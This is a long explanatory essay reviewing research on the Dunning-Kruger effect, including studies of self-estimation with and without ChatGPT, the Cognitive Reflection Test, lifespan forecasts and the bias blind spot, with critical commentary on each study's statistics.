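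The performance route is also large partly because the error is calculated from performance. People's estimates correlated with their performance at only 0.43 for rank and 0.47 for score, so performance was bound to predict their errors strongly. McIntosh and colleagues point this out and regard it as support for the noise-plus-bias account. But it doesn't explain why people's estimates were so vague. One possible reason is that people couldn't tell which of their answers were right.

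The path analysis could easily have missed an effect of this kind. If people who can't judge their answers rely more on what they expected, poor sensitivity should raise low scorers' estimates and lower high scorers' estimates. The analysis estimates a single effect of sensitivity for everybody, so these opposite effects would partly cancel out.

### Giving the worst performers bigger dots

An earlier experiment changed people's performance instead of adjusting for it statistically. In *Wise Up*, McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues (2019) had people point at a dot on a touchscreen or, after a delay, at the place where it had been. One set of trials measured their skill. In a second set, they said after each attempt whether they thought they had hit the dot.

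The Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared even here, which is a little surprising on the dual-burden account because Kruger and Dunning hadn't expected the effect in physical skills such as golf. Less accurate people were also worse at telling their hits from their misses, but in a path analysis this again contributed little to the pattern.

The researchers then repeated the experiment, giving inaccurate people bigger dots and accurate people smaller ones so that everyone hit about half. Accurate people were still better at telling hits from misses, but inaccurate people no longer overestimated themselves more than accurate people did.

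This is better evidence than either path analysis, because the researchers controlled how well people did. It shows that poor insight isn't enough to produce the pattern when everyone performs equally well, but it doesn't rule out that poor insight matters when people perform badly. Suppose Nora and Omar both expect to hit half the dots. Nora has poor insight, so her estimate moves only a fifth of the way from that expectation to her true hit rate, while Omar's moves four-fifths of the way. If they both hit 50 per cent, they both estimate 50, and Nora's poor insight has no effect. If Nora hits only 20 per cent, she estimates 44, whereas with Omar's insight she would have estimated 26.

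McIntosh and colleagues concluded in 2019 that differences in metacognition can contribute to the pattern but are "neither necessary nor sufficient for it". This was more careful than the conclusion of the 2022 study, described in its subtitle as an "empirical refutation" of the dual-burden account.

### Why the two verdicts differ

In 2021 Jansen and colleagues concluded that low scorers are less able to tell whether their answers are correct, which supports the dual-burden account. A year later, McIntosh and colleagues also found this but rejected the account. The two teams disagree mostly about what to call the finding, although their evidence was of different kinds. McIntosh and colleagues measured how well people could judge each answer, while Jansen and colleagues inferred it from the shape of a line through people's overall estimates and suggested modelling confidence ratings as a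 next step. The 2022 data make the inference by Jansen and colleagues more believable, although they come from a different task.

Researchers disagree partly about whether worse judgement counts as a deficit. In 2014, Fleming and Lau described two ways to understand the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the first, low scorers have lower metacognitive sensitivity, as you would expect of people with less information about the answers. In the second, they also have lower efficiency, meaning they are worse at judging themselves even allowing for how little they know. Fleming and Lau thought Kruger and Dunning preferred the second. McIntosh and colleagues call it the stronger and more interesting version of the dual-burden account, and their efficiency result counts against it.

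The 2021 model is about sensitivity. Its error rate, the chance of misjudging an answer, should be higher for low scorers even if everybody is perfectly efficient. Nora and Omar, for example, always pick the answer that seems likelier on each of their 100 puzzles, so if they have to mark every answer as right or wrong, they do best to mark them all as right. Nora will then be mistaken about 31 answers and Omar about 16. So an error rate that falls as scores rise is compatible with the finding that efficiency stays the same.

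Kruger and Dunning may not have needed the stronger version. Their grammar example requires only that people who don't know a rule can't use it to check their work. That is a claim about sensitivity, and the 2022 study supports it, as McIntosh and colleagues partly acknowledge. They reply that the claim is psychologically uninteresting because it holds for any task where people get no feedback. Even if it is uninteresting, the study confirmed one of the account's two main assumptions, so *refutation* is a strong word for what it found.

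The other assumption is that worse judgement causes low scorers' overestimates, and the teams do disagree slightly about the facts here. In the 2021 model, low scorers' worse judgement adds only a little to their overestimates. McIntosh and colleagues found no evidence that it increased overestimates of rank and uncertain evidence that it increased overestimates of score, but with 151 people they were unlikely to detect an effect that small.

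The two teams also asked different questions. Jansen and colleagues found that their model fit slightly better when they added a weakness specific to low scorers. As far as McIntosh and colleagues could tell, differences in metacognition don't drive the pattern. These findings can both be right if that weakness adds only a little to the pattern.

People who consistently follow a wrong rule, like the students who applied one to all ten card puzzles in 1999, are a likely exception, but the 2022 study was poorly suited to detecting them. Its puzzles were grids of shapes, and someone who can't see the pattern in a grid usually has to guess, and may well know that she is guessing. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored 50 per cent or less on either set of puzzles. This removed only two people, but someone who consistently applied a wrong rule could score that low.

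Dunning's compound interest study also asked participants to estimate the chance that each answer was right, and it found the strongest effect among people with a wrong theory. McIntosh and colleagues treat wrong rules as a special case. How unusual that case is depends on how often poor performers have a wrong theory rather than no theory, which probably varies a great deal between topics.

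## When better performers misjudge themselves more

In most of the experiments described so far, the bottom quarter misjudged their rank by much more than the top quarter did. The opposite also happens, and researchers can produce it just by making the test harder.

In *Skilled or unskilled, but still unaware of it*, Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) reported three studies using 12 tasks of varying difficulty, including trivia quizzes. Participants estimated their percentile rank, as in Kruger and Dunning (1999). The best and worst performers were about equally wrong on moderately difficult tasks, but the best were further off on harder ones.

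To see how this can happen, suppose people know very little about how they compare with others and judge themselves mostly by how hard the test felt. The percentiles below are invented.

| Test | Bottom quarter's guess (true rank 12) | Error | Top quarter's guess (true rank 88) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65 | +53 | 75 | −13 |
| Middling | 45 | +33 | 55 | −33 |
| Hard | 25 | +13 | 35 | −53 |

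The top quarter guess 10 points higher than the bottom quarter on all three tests, so the link between people's guesses and their performance stays the same and only the general level of the guesses changes. On the hard test everybody guesses a low rank, which is nearly right for the worst performers and far too low for the best. The worst performers would have guessed almost the same rank if they had done brilliantly, so their accuracy on that test doesn't show that they are good judges of themselves.

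The 1999 studies resemble the top row because participants on average ranked themselves well above the middle. With harder tests, Kruger and Dunning might have concluded that skilled people, rather than unskilled people, don't know how good they are.

Burson and colleagues concluded that noise plus bias is enough to explain who misjudges their rank, as long as the bias can lower people's estimates as well as raise them. This counts strongly against the idea that low scorers are much worse judges in general. It doesn't rule out a small extra weakness in their judgment, like the one Jansen and colleagues later found, which took thousands of people to detect.

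A defender of the dual-burden account can also object that rank depends on other people. A top scorer on a hard quiz may know exactly how many questions she got right but underestimate her rank only because she wrongly thinks everyone else found it easier. Kruger and Dunning had already said that top scorers misjudge their peers. To check this, researchers need participants to estimate their scores as well as their ranks.

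### Too high a score, too low a rank

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, showed that overestimation increases and overplacement decreases as a task gets harder. On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but think they did better than others.

Their explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about anybody else's. In their model, Nora's score on a quiz has two parts: how easy the quiz is for everyone (S), and her own luck or skill (L). Afterwards she has an impression of her score, which contains some error (E). She estimates scores by averaging this impression with what she expected before the quiz. If v stands for how much she thinks each part could vary, the weight she should give to her expectation is:

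for her own score: vE ÷ (vS + vL + vE)

for someone else's score: (vL + vE) ÷ (vS + vL + vE)

The second weight is larger because her impression reflects her own luck and skill but tells her nothing about theirs. (The paper prints the larger weight for a person's own score too. This looks like a slip, since Nora would then expect everybody to score the same as she did.)

Suppose vS is 2 and the others are 1, so the weights are a quarter and a half. Nora expects an average score of 5 out of 10 for both herself and Omar. The quiz turns out to be very hard, and her impression that she got 1 is correct. She estimates 2 for herself and 3 for Omar, so she overestimates her own score but still thinks Omar did better. If the quiz had been easy and she had got 9, she would have estimated 8 for herself and 7 for Omar.

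To test this, Moore and Healy gave 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of science, films, history, sport, geography and music. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and they earned more for accurate estimates. The table gives the averages, in questions. Overplacement is how far ahead of the other person participants thought they were, minus how far ahead they really were.

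| Quiz | True score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, people thought they had got twice as many answers right as they had, but also thought the other person had beaten them. Across the 18 quizzes, the two errors had a correlation of −0.64. People showed no better-than-average effect before the quizzes, when they expected an average score of 5.36 both for themselves and for the other person. They got full feedback after every round, but their estimates of their own scores didn't steadily improve.

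Moore and Healy use the same reasoning to explain why experienced drivers think they are better than average, while learners, who still find driving hard, think they are worse. In another study they cite, students put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6 per cent on average.

It also helps explain why two studies found different errors. McIntosh and colleagues' participants, who found the shape puzzles fairly easy, underestimated their scores but ranked themselves above the middle. Jansen and colleagues' participants overestimated their scores on the harder logic questions, but not their ranks.

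Moore and Healy compared results across quizzes, not between good and bad performers on the same quiz, so they didn't test the dual-burden account. But their results partly support the objection to Burson and colleagues, because people knew more about their own scores than about other people's.

### Higher scores with a chatbot

People can score higher with a chatbot's help without learning anything. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans the 20 law-school logic questions that Jansen and colleagues had used. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per question. They averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 for Jansen and colleagues' participants, who had worked alone. But the ChatGPT users overestimated their scores, thinking they had got 16.5 right on average.

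The team later published the work as *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. Aalto University announced it under an even stronger headline, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which the team's second study doesn't support. That study had its own comparison group, and all participants could earn extra money by estimating their scores accurately.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without (207 people) |
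|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the second study, ChatGPT raised scores and estimates by about the same amount, so the overestimate hardly changed. People's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones hardly changed either. This ability, called sensitivity, is measured as the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. AI users seemed much more overconfident than people working alone in the first study only because the people working alone, who were Jansen and colleagues' participants, had overestimated by just 1.4 questions. The people without ChatGPT in the second study overestimated by almost three times as much on the same questions, so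 something about the samples or the procedure made a large difference.

Much of the AI users' error seems to have come from overestimating the chatbot. Before starting the first study, they expected to get 16.0 questions right. Afterwards they thought ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7, but it averaged 13.7. More than half of them described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Someone who does this has to estimate the chatbot's score to estimate their own. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and someone who copied from a better one might be right to expect 17.

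Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI, but their low scorers still overestimated themselves more than their high scorers did. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3, an overestimate of 4.5 questions, while the highest-scoring group averaged 16 and guessed 17.7, an overestimate of 1.7. The second study also found a larger overestimate in the lowest-scoring group.

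The term that disappeared comes from the researchers' statistical model, which adds a general bias to each person's skill, then divides by a number representing noise. If that number is 1, people's estimates rise with skill as they should, but all start too high. If it is above 1, the estimates bunch together and rise too slowly. The number was 1.78 for Jansen and colleagues' participants and 1.01 for those using ChatGPT. In the second study, it was 1.53 without ChatGPT and 1.13 with it.

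Low scorers can overestimate more even when the noise is exactly 1, because nobody can guess above 20. With the bias from the first study, someone skilled enough to score 11 would guess about 14.4, and someone skilled enough to score 16 would guess about 18. The model also gives everyone in a group the same noise, so it can't show whether low scorers have a special weakness, with or without AI.

The meaning of a low score is also unclear when most people are using the same chatbot. A low scorer may be bad at logic, may have overruled a correct answer, or may have happened to get worse answers from ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they had done.

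The finding that people who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately needs similar care. The researchers measured this knowledge by having people rate themselves on a questionnaire. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies, but didn't score any higher. These correlations are small, and people who rate themselves generously on one thing may also do so on another. Other parts of the questionnaire, such as practical use of AI, had weaker links with overestimation, most of them too weak to distinguish from zero.

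In a newer experiment, reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, every group underestimated rather than overestimated its scores, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI alone. The differences among the five groups were small enough to be due to chance.

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) disputes the common claim that AI simply makes the Dunning-Kruger effect worse. Koch proposes that AI separates four things that usually go together: the quality of people's work, how well they understand it, how able they think they are, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. The paper has no new data and relies heavily on Fernandes and colleagues, so its claim that AI worsens self-judgement is weaker than it appears. Koch has better support for the distinction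 between output and understanding, citing a field experiment in which students with a chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice sessions, then 17 per cent worse than other students once the chatbot was removed.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six AI models, now outdated, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Overconfidence was greater in weaker models and on questions about rare languages. The paper does not rule out a purely statistical cause. Its tables are also hard to reconcile with its conclusion, because a measure of overestimation rises with performance and the correlations are identical for the 37 languages and the six models.

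### What the question asks for

Factors other than difficulty also change how people rate themselves. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* that Alexander Hall and Kevin Smith studied 1,985 students on an introductory politics course at the University of Nebraska over eleven semesters. The students took a 42-question test on American politics and government, and scored about 60 per cent on average. They also rated their knowledge from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning they could run a presidential campaign. Their ratings were modest, and the third of students who happened to take the test before rating themselves gave ratings no lower than the rest.

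Hall and Smith suggest that people assume they did better than average on a test they have just taken, but are humbler about their knowledge of a whole subject. The 1999 results don't fit this well, because the bottom quarter in the logic study ranked their general ability higher than their test score. A likelier explanation is that the politics students didn't have to compare themselves with anyone, and that the top of their scale, running a presidential campaign, was a very high standard.

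The study is also weaker evidence against the Dunning-Kruger pattern than it seems. Hall and Smith sorted students into fifths by score and by self-rating, subtracted one ranking from the other, and found an average gap close to zero. If they formed both sets of fifths within the same group of students, the average gap had to be about zero, however badly individual students misjudged themselves. And an average over all students can't show whether the lowest scorers overrated themselves.

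*A Robust Negative Relationship Between Self-Reports of Social Skills and Performance Measures* (Heck, Brown and Chabris, 2024) reports that people who claimed better social skills did worse on tests of social intelligence. In two studies, 927 people rated how much they agreed that they had better social skills than the average person. They also took three tests, in which they interpreted short films of moving shapes, recognized emotions in photographs, and worked out what people in written scenarios would feel. The correlation between claimed skill and test performance was −0.26 in the first study and −0.37 in the second. In the second study, those who claimed to be above average scored 10 percentage points lower than everyone else, and only a third of them scored above the median.

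Regression to the mean alone can't make low scorers rate themselves above high scorers. If people know only a little about their ability, low scorers rate themselves slightly below high scorers. If they know nothing, both groups give the same average rating, and the correlation between ratings and scores is zero. More noise can't make the correlation negative, and neither can a general tendency to boast, which raises everyone's rating. In the second study, though, the bottom quarter gave themselves an average of 3.7 out of 5 and the top quarter 2.8. Many people wrongly believe the 1999 graphs show this pattern, with the worst performers the most confident.

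Something must therefore have made low scorers claim more social skill or high scorers claim less. Heck and colleagues suggest that people define social skill in their own ways, so someone who is lively at parties may be right to call herself socially skilled and still be bad at reading faces. Socially intelligent people may also know boasting is unwise. The researchers say their data can't show whether low scorers lacked the insight to judge themselves.

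Careless answers may also have contributed. Participants who agreed with statements without much thought and rushed the tests would have produced a negative correlation between self-ratings and scores. People who claimed better social skills also did worse on vocabulary and visual puzzles, which hints at this. In the second study, claims to be more intelligent than average were unrelated to intelligence scores, although self-rated and measured intelligence usually correlate at about 0.3. But carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the link between claimed social skill and low social intelligence remained, at about half its size, after the researchers controlled for general intelligence and for how well people thought they had done.

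The same people were slightly better judges when the question was more specific. After each social test, they estimated how many of the ten items they had got right, and these estimates correlated *positively* with their scores, at 0.14. For the vocabulary test and visual puzzles, the correlation was 0.35. Unlike "better social skills", the number of questions someone got right isn't open to interpretation.

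## Noticing a tempting wrong answer

People can wrongly believe they have solved a problem even when it has one clear answer. Suppose you pay $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? It is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05, but about two-thirds of people say 10 cents. At that price, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

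This is the first of three questions in the Cognitive Reflection Test. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, described the test as a measure of people's ability or disposition to "resist reporting the first response that comes to mind". The test measures something like a bias because people's mistakes lean in a predictable direction, as they do with anchoring. Most people who get the question wrong give the same answer, whereas mistakes caused only by poor arithmetic would be scattered. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, a researcher's summary of 59 studies with over 73,000 participants, reports that 10 cents is a very tempting answer both online and on paper. It also tempts people who can certainly add. Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, note that many students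 at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave this answer.

Arithmetic still matters, since somebody who rejects 10 cents has to work out the right answer. But newer versions of the test include questions that need almost none. For example, if you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in? (You are in second place, though it is tempting to say first.)

### Estimated and actual scores

In *Dunning–Kruger effects in reasoning* (2017), Pennycook, Ross and colleagues gave 183 people on Mechanical Turk eight of these newer questions, because many people there had already seen the original three. Afterwards, participants estimated that they had got an average of 5.6 right, but their average score was 3.9.

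People who got two or fewer right averaged 1.4 but thought they had got 4.8, which is 3.4 times their actual score. Those who got three or four right overestimated by a factor of 1.7, and those who got five or six right by a factor of 1.1. People who got seven right thought they had got 6.4, on average. The averages were almost the same in a second study of 341 people, whose lowest scorers also overestimated by a factor of 3.4.

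Pennycook and colleagues argue that regression to the mean can't explain this, because the lowest scorers overestimated their scores by a factor of 3.4 while the highest scorers underestimated theirs by a factor of only 1.1. Ratios exaggerate the contrast, since an error of one question doubles a score of 1 but changes a score of 7 by only a seventh. The lowest scorers were also further off when the errors are counted in questions, but the noise-plus-bias account predicts that.

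Readers can use the published figures to check whether the lowest scorers made any extra error. Estimates correlated with scores at 0.38. (The paper prints this with a minus sign, evidently by mistake, since estimates rose with scores.) Given the spread of estimates and scores, a straight line fitted to the data shows estimates rising by 0.27 of a question for each extra right answer.

| Group | Average score | Average estimate | Estimate the straight line predicts |
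|---|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer right | 1.42 | 4.78 | 4.92 |
| Everyone | 3.88 | 5.59 | 5.59 |
| Seven right | 7.00 | 6.36 | 6.44 |

The lowest scorers overestimated themselves by slightly *less* than the line predicts. A sample of 183 people is too small to reveal a slight bend like the one Jansen and colleagues found, but vague self-knowledge and general optimism are enough to explain these averages.

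Luck on the test can't be the whole explanation either. In the second study, participants also did 16 problems designed to reveal other biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely next. People who did worse on these problems overestimated their Cognitive Reflection Test scores more. The correlation was only 0.15, but as with the Maastricht students' earlier grades, luck on a single test can't have produced it.

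These studies bear directly on whether intelligent people are less aware of their biases, because the researchers compared what people believed with errors they had actually made. The lowest scorers in the first study got 6.6 questions wrong on average but thought they had got 3.2 wrong, so they missed about half of their errors. People with seven right had made one error but thought they had made 1.6. By this measure, less able people are less aware, although West and colleagues found that people who do better on the same test have slightly larger bias blind spots.

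### People who say they like thinking

Pennycook and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire on "need for cognition", or how much people engage in and enjoy hard thinking. Participants rated how well each of 20 statements, such as "I enjoy solving problems that require hard thinking", described them.

If people knew their own habits of thought, their answers to the questionnaire about those habits should track their actual test scores more closely than their estimated scores. In the first study, the answers correlated 0.31 with estimated scores and 0.25 with actual scores, a difference small enough to be chance. People who only thought they had done well therefore described themselves as keen thinkers about as much as people who had done well.

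How much people said they liked thinking correlated positively with their actual scores, so unreflective people claimed to like it a little less than reflective people did. But they rated themselves higher, relative to other people, than their test results would suggest.

To test this further, the researchers subtracted each person's standing on the questionnaire from their standing on the Cognitive Reflection Test. People who did badly on the 16 bias problems tended to rank higher on the questionnaire than on the test, which the researchers interpret as a Dunning-Kruger effect in how people describe their thinking. A simpler possible explanation is that two reasoning tests usually have more in common with each other than either has with a questionnaire, so somebody who does badly on one test will probably do badly on the other, whatever they say about themselves. The pattern was also much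 weaker than the one for estimated scores, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation compared with 45 per cent.

Still, the low correlations matter because hundreds of studies have used this questionnaire to measure how analytically people think, and it only weakly predicts whether they will stop to check an answer like 10 cents.

### Why the wrong answer feels right

People who give the tempting answer often don't seem to notice that there was a trap. Frederick asked participants what share of people would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who had given the tempting answer, 10 cents, said 92 per cent, and those who had given the correct answer, 5 cents, said 62 per cent. Frederick argued that the second group had thought of 10 cents and crossed it out, so they knew other people might not.

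People miss the trap partly because they take the ease of an answer as a sign that it is right. *Intuitive Errors Predict Overconfidence on the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Thompson and colleagues told people to give the first answer that came to mind and then rate how right it felt. Faster answers felt more right but were no more accurate. On this account, someone who thinks of 10 cents at once feels sure and moves on, while someone who struggles and ends up with 35 cents has a reason to doubt the result.

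A comparison with ordinary quiz questions supports the idea that the tempting answers matter. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 59 people answered the three reflection questions and ten general-knowledge questions. On average, they got 62 per cent of the reflection questions right but thought they had got 80 per cent, while they got 66 per cent of the knowledge questions right but thought they had got 59 per cent. Since the same people did about equally well on both tests but were overconfident only on the first, neither a general tendency to be overconfident nor the difficulty of the questions can account for the difference.

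People who give the tempting wrong answer may still sense that something is wrong. Pennycook and colleagues cite an experiment by De Neys and colleagues in which people who answered 10 cents were about 82 per cent confident, compared with 97 per cent on a version of the problem without a tempting wrong answer. They suggest that people often detect a conflict but don't act on it. I expect 82 per cent confidence feels much like being sure, and it is far too high for an answer that is always wrong.

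Coutinho and colleagues tested the idea by separating tempting errors, such as 10 cents, from all other wrong answers. They gave seven questions to 169 female students at Zayed University in Abu Dhabi, then asked them how many they had got right.

| Group | Students | Average score out of 7 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 70 | 0.56 | 4.81 |
| Second | 50 | 2.00 | 4.94 |
| Third | 37 | 3.00 | 4.68 |
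| Highest | 12 | 4.25 | 5.25 |

The students' estimates hardly depended on their scores. Regression to the mean is a particular concern because the seven questions had a low internal consistency, 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Much of the difference between the groups could therefore be luck.

A student's overestimate grew by 1.00 questions with each tempting error and by 0.84 with each non-tempting error. The researchers concluded that tempting errors were the stronger predictor of overconfidence.

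Any error that a student doesn't notice adds exactly 1 to her overestimate. Suppose Nora thinks she got 5 right and actually did. If she had made one more mistake without noticing, she would have scored 4 but still estimated 5. So the figure of 1.00 means that students who made more tempting errors didn't lower their estimates at all. The figure of 0.84 means that students lowered their estimates by about a sixth of a question for each error of another kind.

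Among the lowest scorers, the figures were 0.91 and 0.66, so each error of another kind lowered their estimates by about a third of a question. This fits the idea that tempting errors are harder to notice, but the evidence is weak. Coutinho and colleagues don't report a test of the difference between the two kinds of error, and a rough calculation from their standard errors suggests it is borderline statistically significant. They also didn't time the answers, so they couldn't check whether the tempting ones came faster.

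Neither kind of error predicted overestimation among the best students, and the researchers suggest that these students are warier of answers that come easily. That may be true, but the highest group had only 12 students, and everyone in the third group had exactly three right answers. With so little variation in the number of errors, the analysis could hardly have found a relationship.

The students also rated how much they trusted their intuition. Those who trusted it more gave higher estimates of their scores, but they didn't make tempting errors more often or score lower. Answers to the questionnaire on enjoying thought were likewise related to students' estimated scores but not to their actual scores.

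The tempting answers resemble the wrong rules that some students followed in the card puzzles and the compound interest question. The dual-burden account is most convincing for errors like these, although people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong often have the knowledge they need and skip a simple check.

### Forecasting one's own lifespan

More intelligent people also tend to have more accurate beliefs about their own future. Dawson (2025), in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, used a survey of 3,946 people over 50 in England. Interviewers asked them up to nine times between 2002 and 2019 how likely they were to live to a given age, such as 75 or 85. Dawson compared their answers with official life tables, adjusting for health, lifestyle and how long their parents had lived. The average error was about 18 percentage points. Tests including memory tasks and number puzzles measured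 IQ.

The University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025) reports that people in the lowest 2.5 per cent for IQ made errors more than twice as large as those in the highest 2.5 per cent. ScienceBlog's *Higher IQ Predicts Better Life Decisions* gives the predicted errors as 26.4 points for people two standard deviations below average IQ and 12.1 points for people two standard deviations above, a reduction of about 18 per cent for each standard deviation.

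This figure matches Dawson's estimate from genetic data, which is larger than the one from the IQ tests themselves. The genetic method, Mendelian randomization, relies on the fact that chance decides which variants children inherit from their parents. If variants linked to IQ affect forecasts only through IQ, researchers can use them to estimate its effect, much as they would use a lottery. But the same variants might also affect forecasts in other ways, for example through personality. When Dawson used people's test scores directly, errors were only about 7 to 11 per cent smaller for each standard deviation, depending on the direction of the error and what else the analysis took into account. At that rate, people at the bottom of the range would make errors roughly one and a half times as large as people at the top. (Luck on the IQ tests would make this second estimate too small, so the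 truth could lie between the two.)

The usual regression objection doesn't apply here, because IQ isn't used to calculate the error. *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* (Dolan, 2025) quotes Dawson as saying that people with lower IQs were "just more wrong in both optimistic and pessimistic directions". Their answers also varied more from one interview to the next.

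A life table gives only an average, and someone whose forecast differs from it may know something about their own prospects. Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Who can predict their own Demise?* by checking older Americans' forecasts against who died. They too found that people with lower cognitive ability predicted less accurately.

But a poor forecaster may know that her forecast is poor. The less able Americans changed their answers more between interviews, which Bago d'Uva and colleagues interpret as a sign that these people were rightly less confident in their answers. Accuracy differed most between people with good and poor numerical skills, so some of the worst forecasters may have had a reasonable idea of their prospects but struggled to express it as a percentage.

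## Do abler people claim to be less biased?

People who score low on the Cognitive Reflection Test miss more of their own errors than high scorers do. The idea that abler people are *less* aware of their biases comes from a different kind of study, in which people rate how prone to bias they and others are. West, Meserve and Stanovich ran the best-known study of this kind in 2012. They adapted a measure from social psychologists studying why people who disagree so often think each other biased.

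### Rating yourself and the average American

In the first survey by Pronin and colleagues, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases. One was the self-serving tendency to take credit for success but blame failure on outside causes, such as poor teaching. The descriptions used "effect" and "tendency" instead of "bias" so that the questions wouldn't sound like accusations. The students rated how much they and the average American showed each tendency, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). Their ratings averaged 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

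Students at a prestigious university might be right to think they reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students on the next year's course to compare themselves with their classmates instead. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80 and was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from using the average American as the comparison.

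The first group also rated one of their parents as less biased than the average American, and about as biased as themselves. This suggests that people are not simply flattering themselves. It also shows that people can rate someone favourably without seeing into that person's mind, which matters for the explanation Pronin later developed.

The second survey added three failings that are hard to overlook: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long a task will take. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, though the difference could have been due to chance. Pronin and colleagues argued that people admit to failings they can see. Someone who misses a deadline can't help noticing the mistake, but a self-serving judgement feels like any other judgement to the person making it.

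Their third survey tested this on 76 travellers at San Francisco airport. Six psychology students had rated 16 biases for how aware people become of them and how badly they reflect on a person. The travellers rated themselves about half a point less biased than other travellers on the biases that are hard to notice, but almost the same on the others.

Biases that were harder to notice also tended to reflect worse on people, with a correlation of 0.49. The travellers' claimed advantage correlated 0.70 with how bad a bias looked and −0.42 with how noticeable it was. By a rough calculation from these figures, when the other rating is held constant, the correlation with looking bad stays at about 0.6, while the correlation with being noticeable shrinks to about −0.1. Sixteen biases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the travellers seem to have been denying unflattering faults more than invisible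 ones. Pronin and colleagues thought the two causes reinforce each other, because people try to get rid of the ugly faults they notice, so the ones that remain are mostly unnoticed.

In another study, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then described the better-than-average effect, said that 70 to 80 per cent of people show it, and asked the students how they would score on the most objective measures available. Only 19 of the 79 expected a less favourable result than their own rating. If these students were typical of Stanford, only about 45 of the 91 could have been in the better half, so at least 34 of the 79 were wrong and too few admitted it. But many of those who stood by their ratings may have been right, and there is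 no way to tell from the study which ones were.

### Judging yourself by your thoughts

In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, Pronin and Kugler (2007) proposed that people use different evidence to judge bias in themselves and in others. Suppose Nora and Omar are arguing about whether a grammar quiz was fair. Nora checks herself for bias by searching her thoughts for a wish to excuse her bad mark. She doesn't find one, because biases mostly work without a person noticing, so she concludes that she is being fair. But she judges whether Omar is biased by what he does, and notices that he got a good mark and is praising the quiz.

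Pronin's chapter in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (2009) describes the experiments behind this "introspection illusion". In one, people took what they believed was a test of social intelligence and learned that they had done badly. They talked aloud about whether the test was valid, rated its validity, and then said how much their score might have biased that rating. Observers who saw the score and the rating thought people were more biased the more harshly they had rated the test (a correlation of 0.48). How biased the test-takers thought they were was only weakly related to how harshly they had rated the test (0.17).

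Half of the observers also heard a recording of the test-taker's thoughts, but they saw just as much bias as the other observers did. Distrust of the recordings probably doesn't explain this, because when the researchers asked new groups of observers, most considered the thoughts genuine. So the difference arises partly because we give our own thoughts more weight as evidence, and not only because we can't hear what other people are thinking.

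A second experiment, in which people rated their own traits, gave similar results, with correlations of 0.34 for observers and 0.09 for the people themselves. Each experiment had only about 30 people judging themselves, and by a rough calculation, chance could explain the difference between the correlations in either experiment. Still, both differences are in the same direction, and participants also reported using different evidence.

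People even seem to define bias differently for themselves than for others. Pronin and Kugler asked students to imagine a roulette wheel that had landed on red four times in a row, and to say whether being biased would mean thinking that black must be due or placing a large bet on black. Of those who imagined themselves at the table, 68 per cent chose the thought, compared with 42 per cent of those who imagined somebody called Linda.

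In another experiment that Pronin describes in the same chapter, people treated a feeling as a sign of bias. Students at a selective American university read about a supposed plan to mark down applicants from the north-eastern states. The researchers expected students from those states to be annoyed and to take their annoyance as a sign that they weren't objective. Everyone got the plan on purple paper, and the experimenter told some of them that other people had found the colour irritating. Among the north-eastern students, those who were told this rated themselves as less biased than the others did. The plan was equally bad for both groups, but the students who had been told about the colour could blame their annoyance on the paper instead of taking it as a sign of bias.

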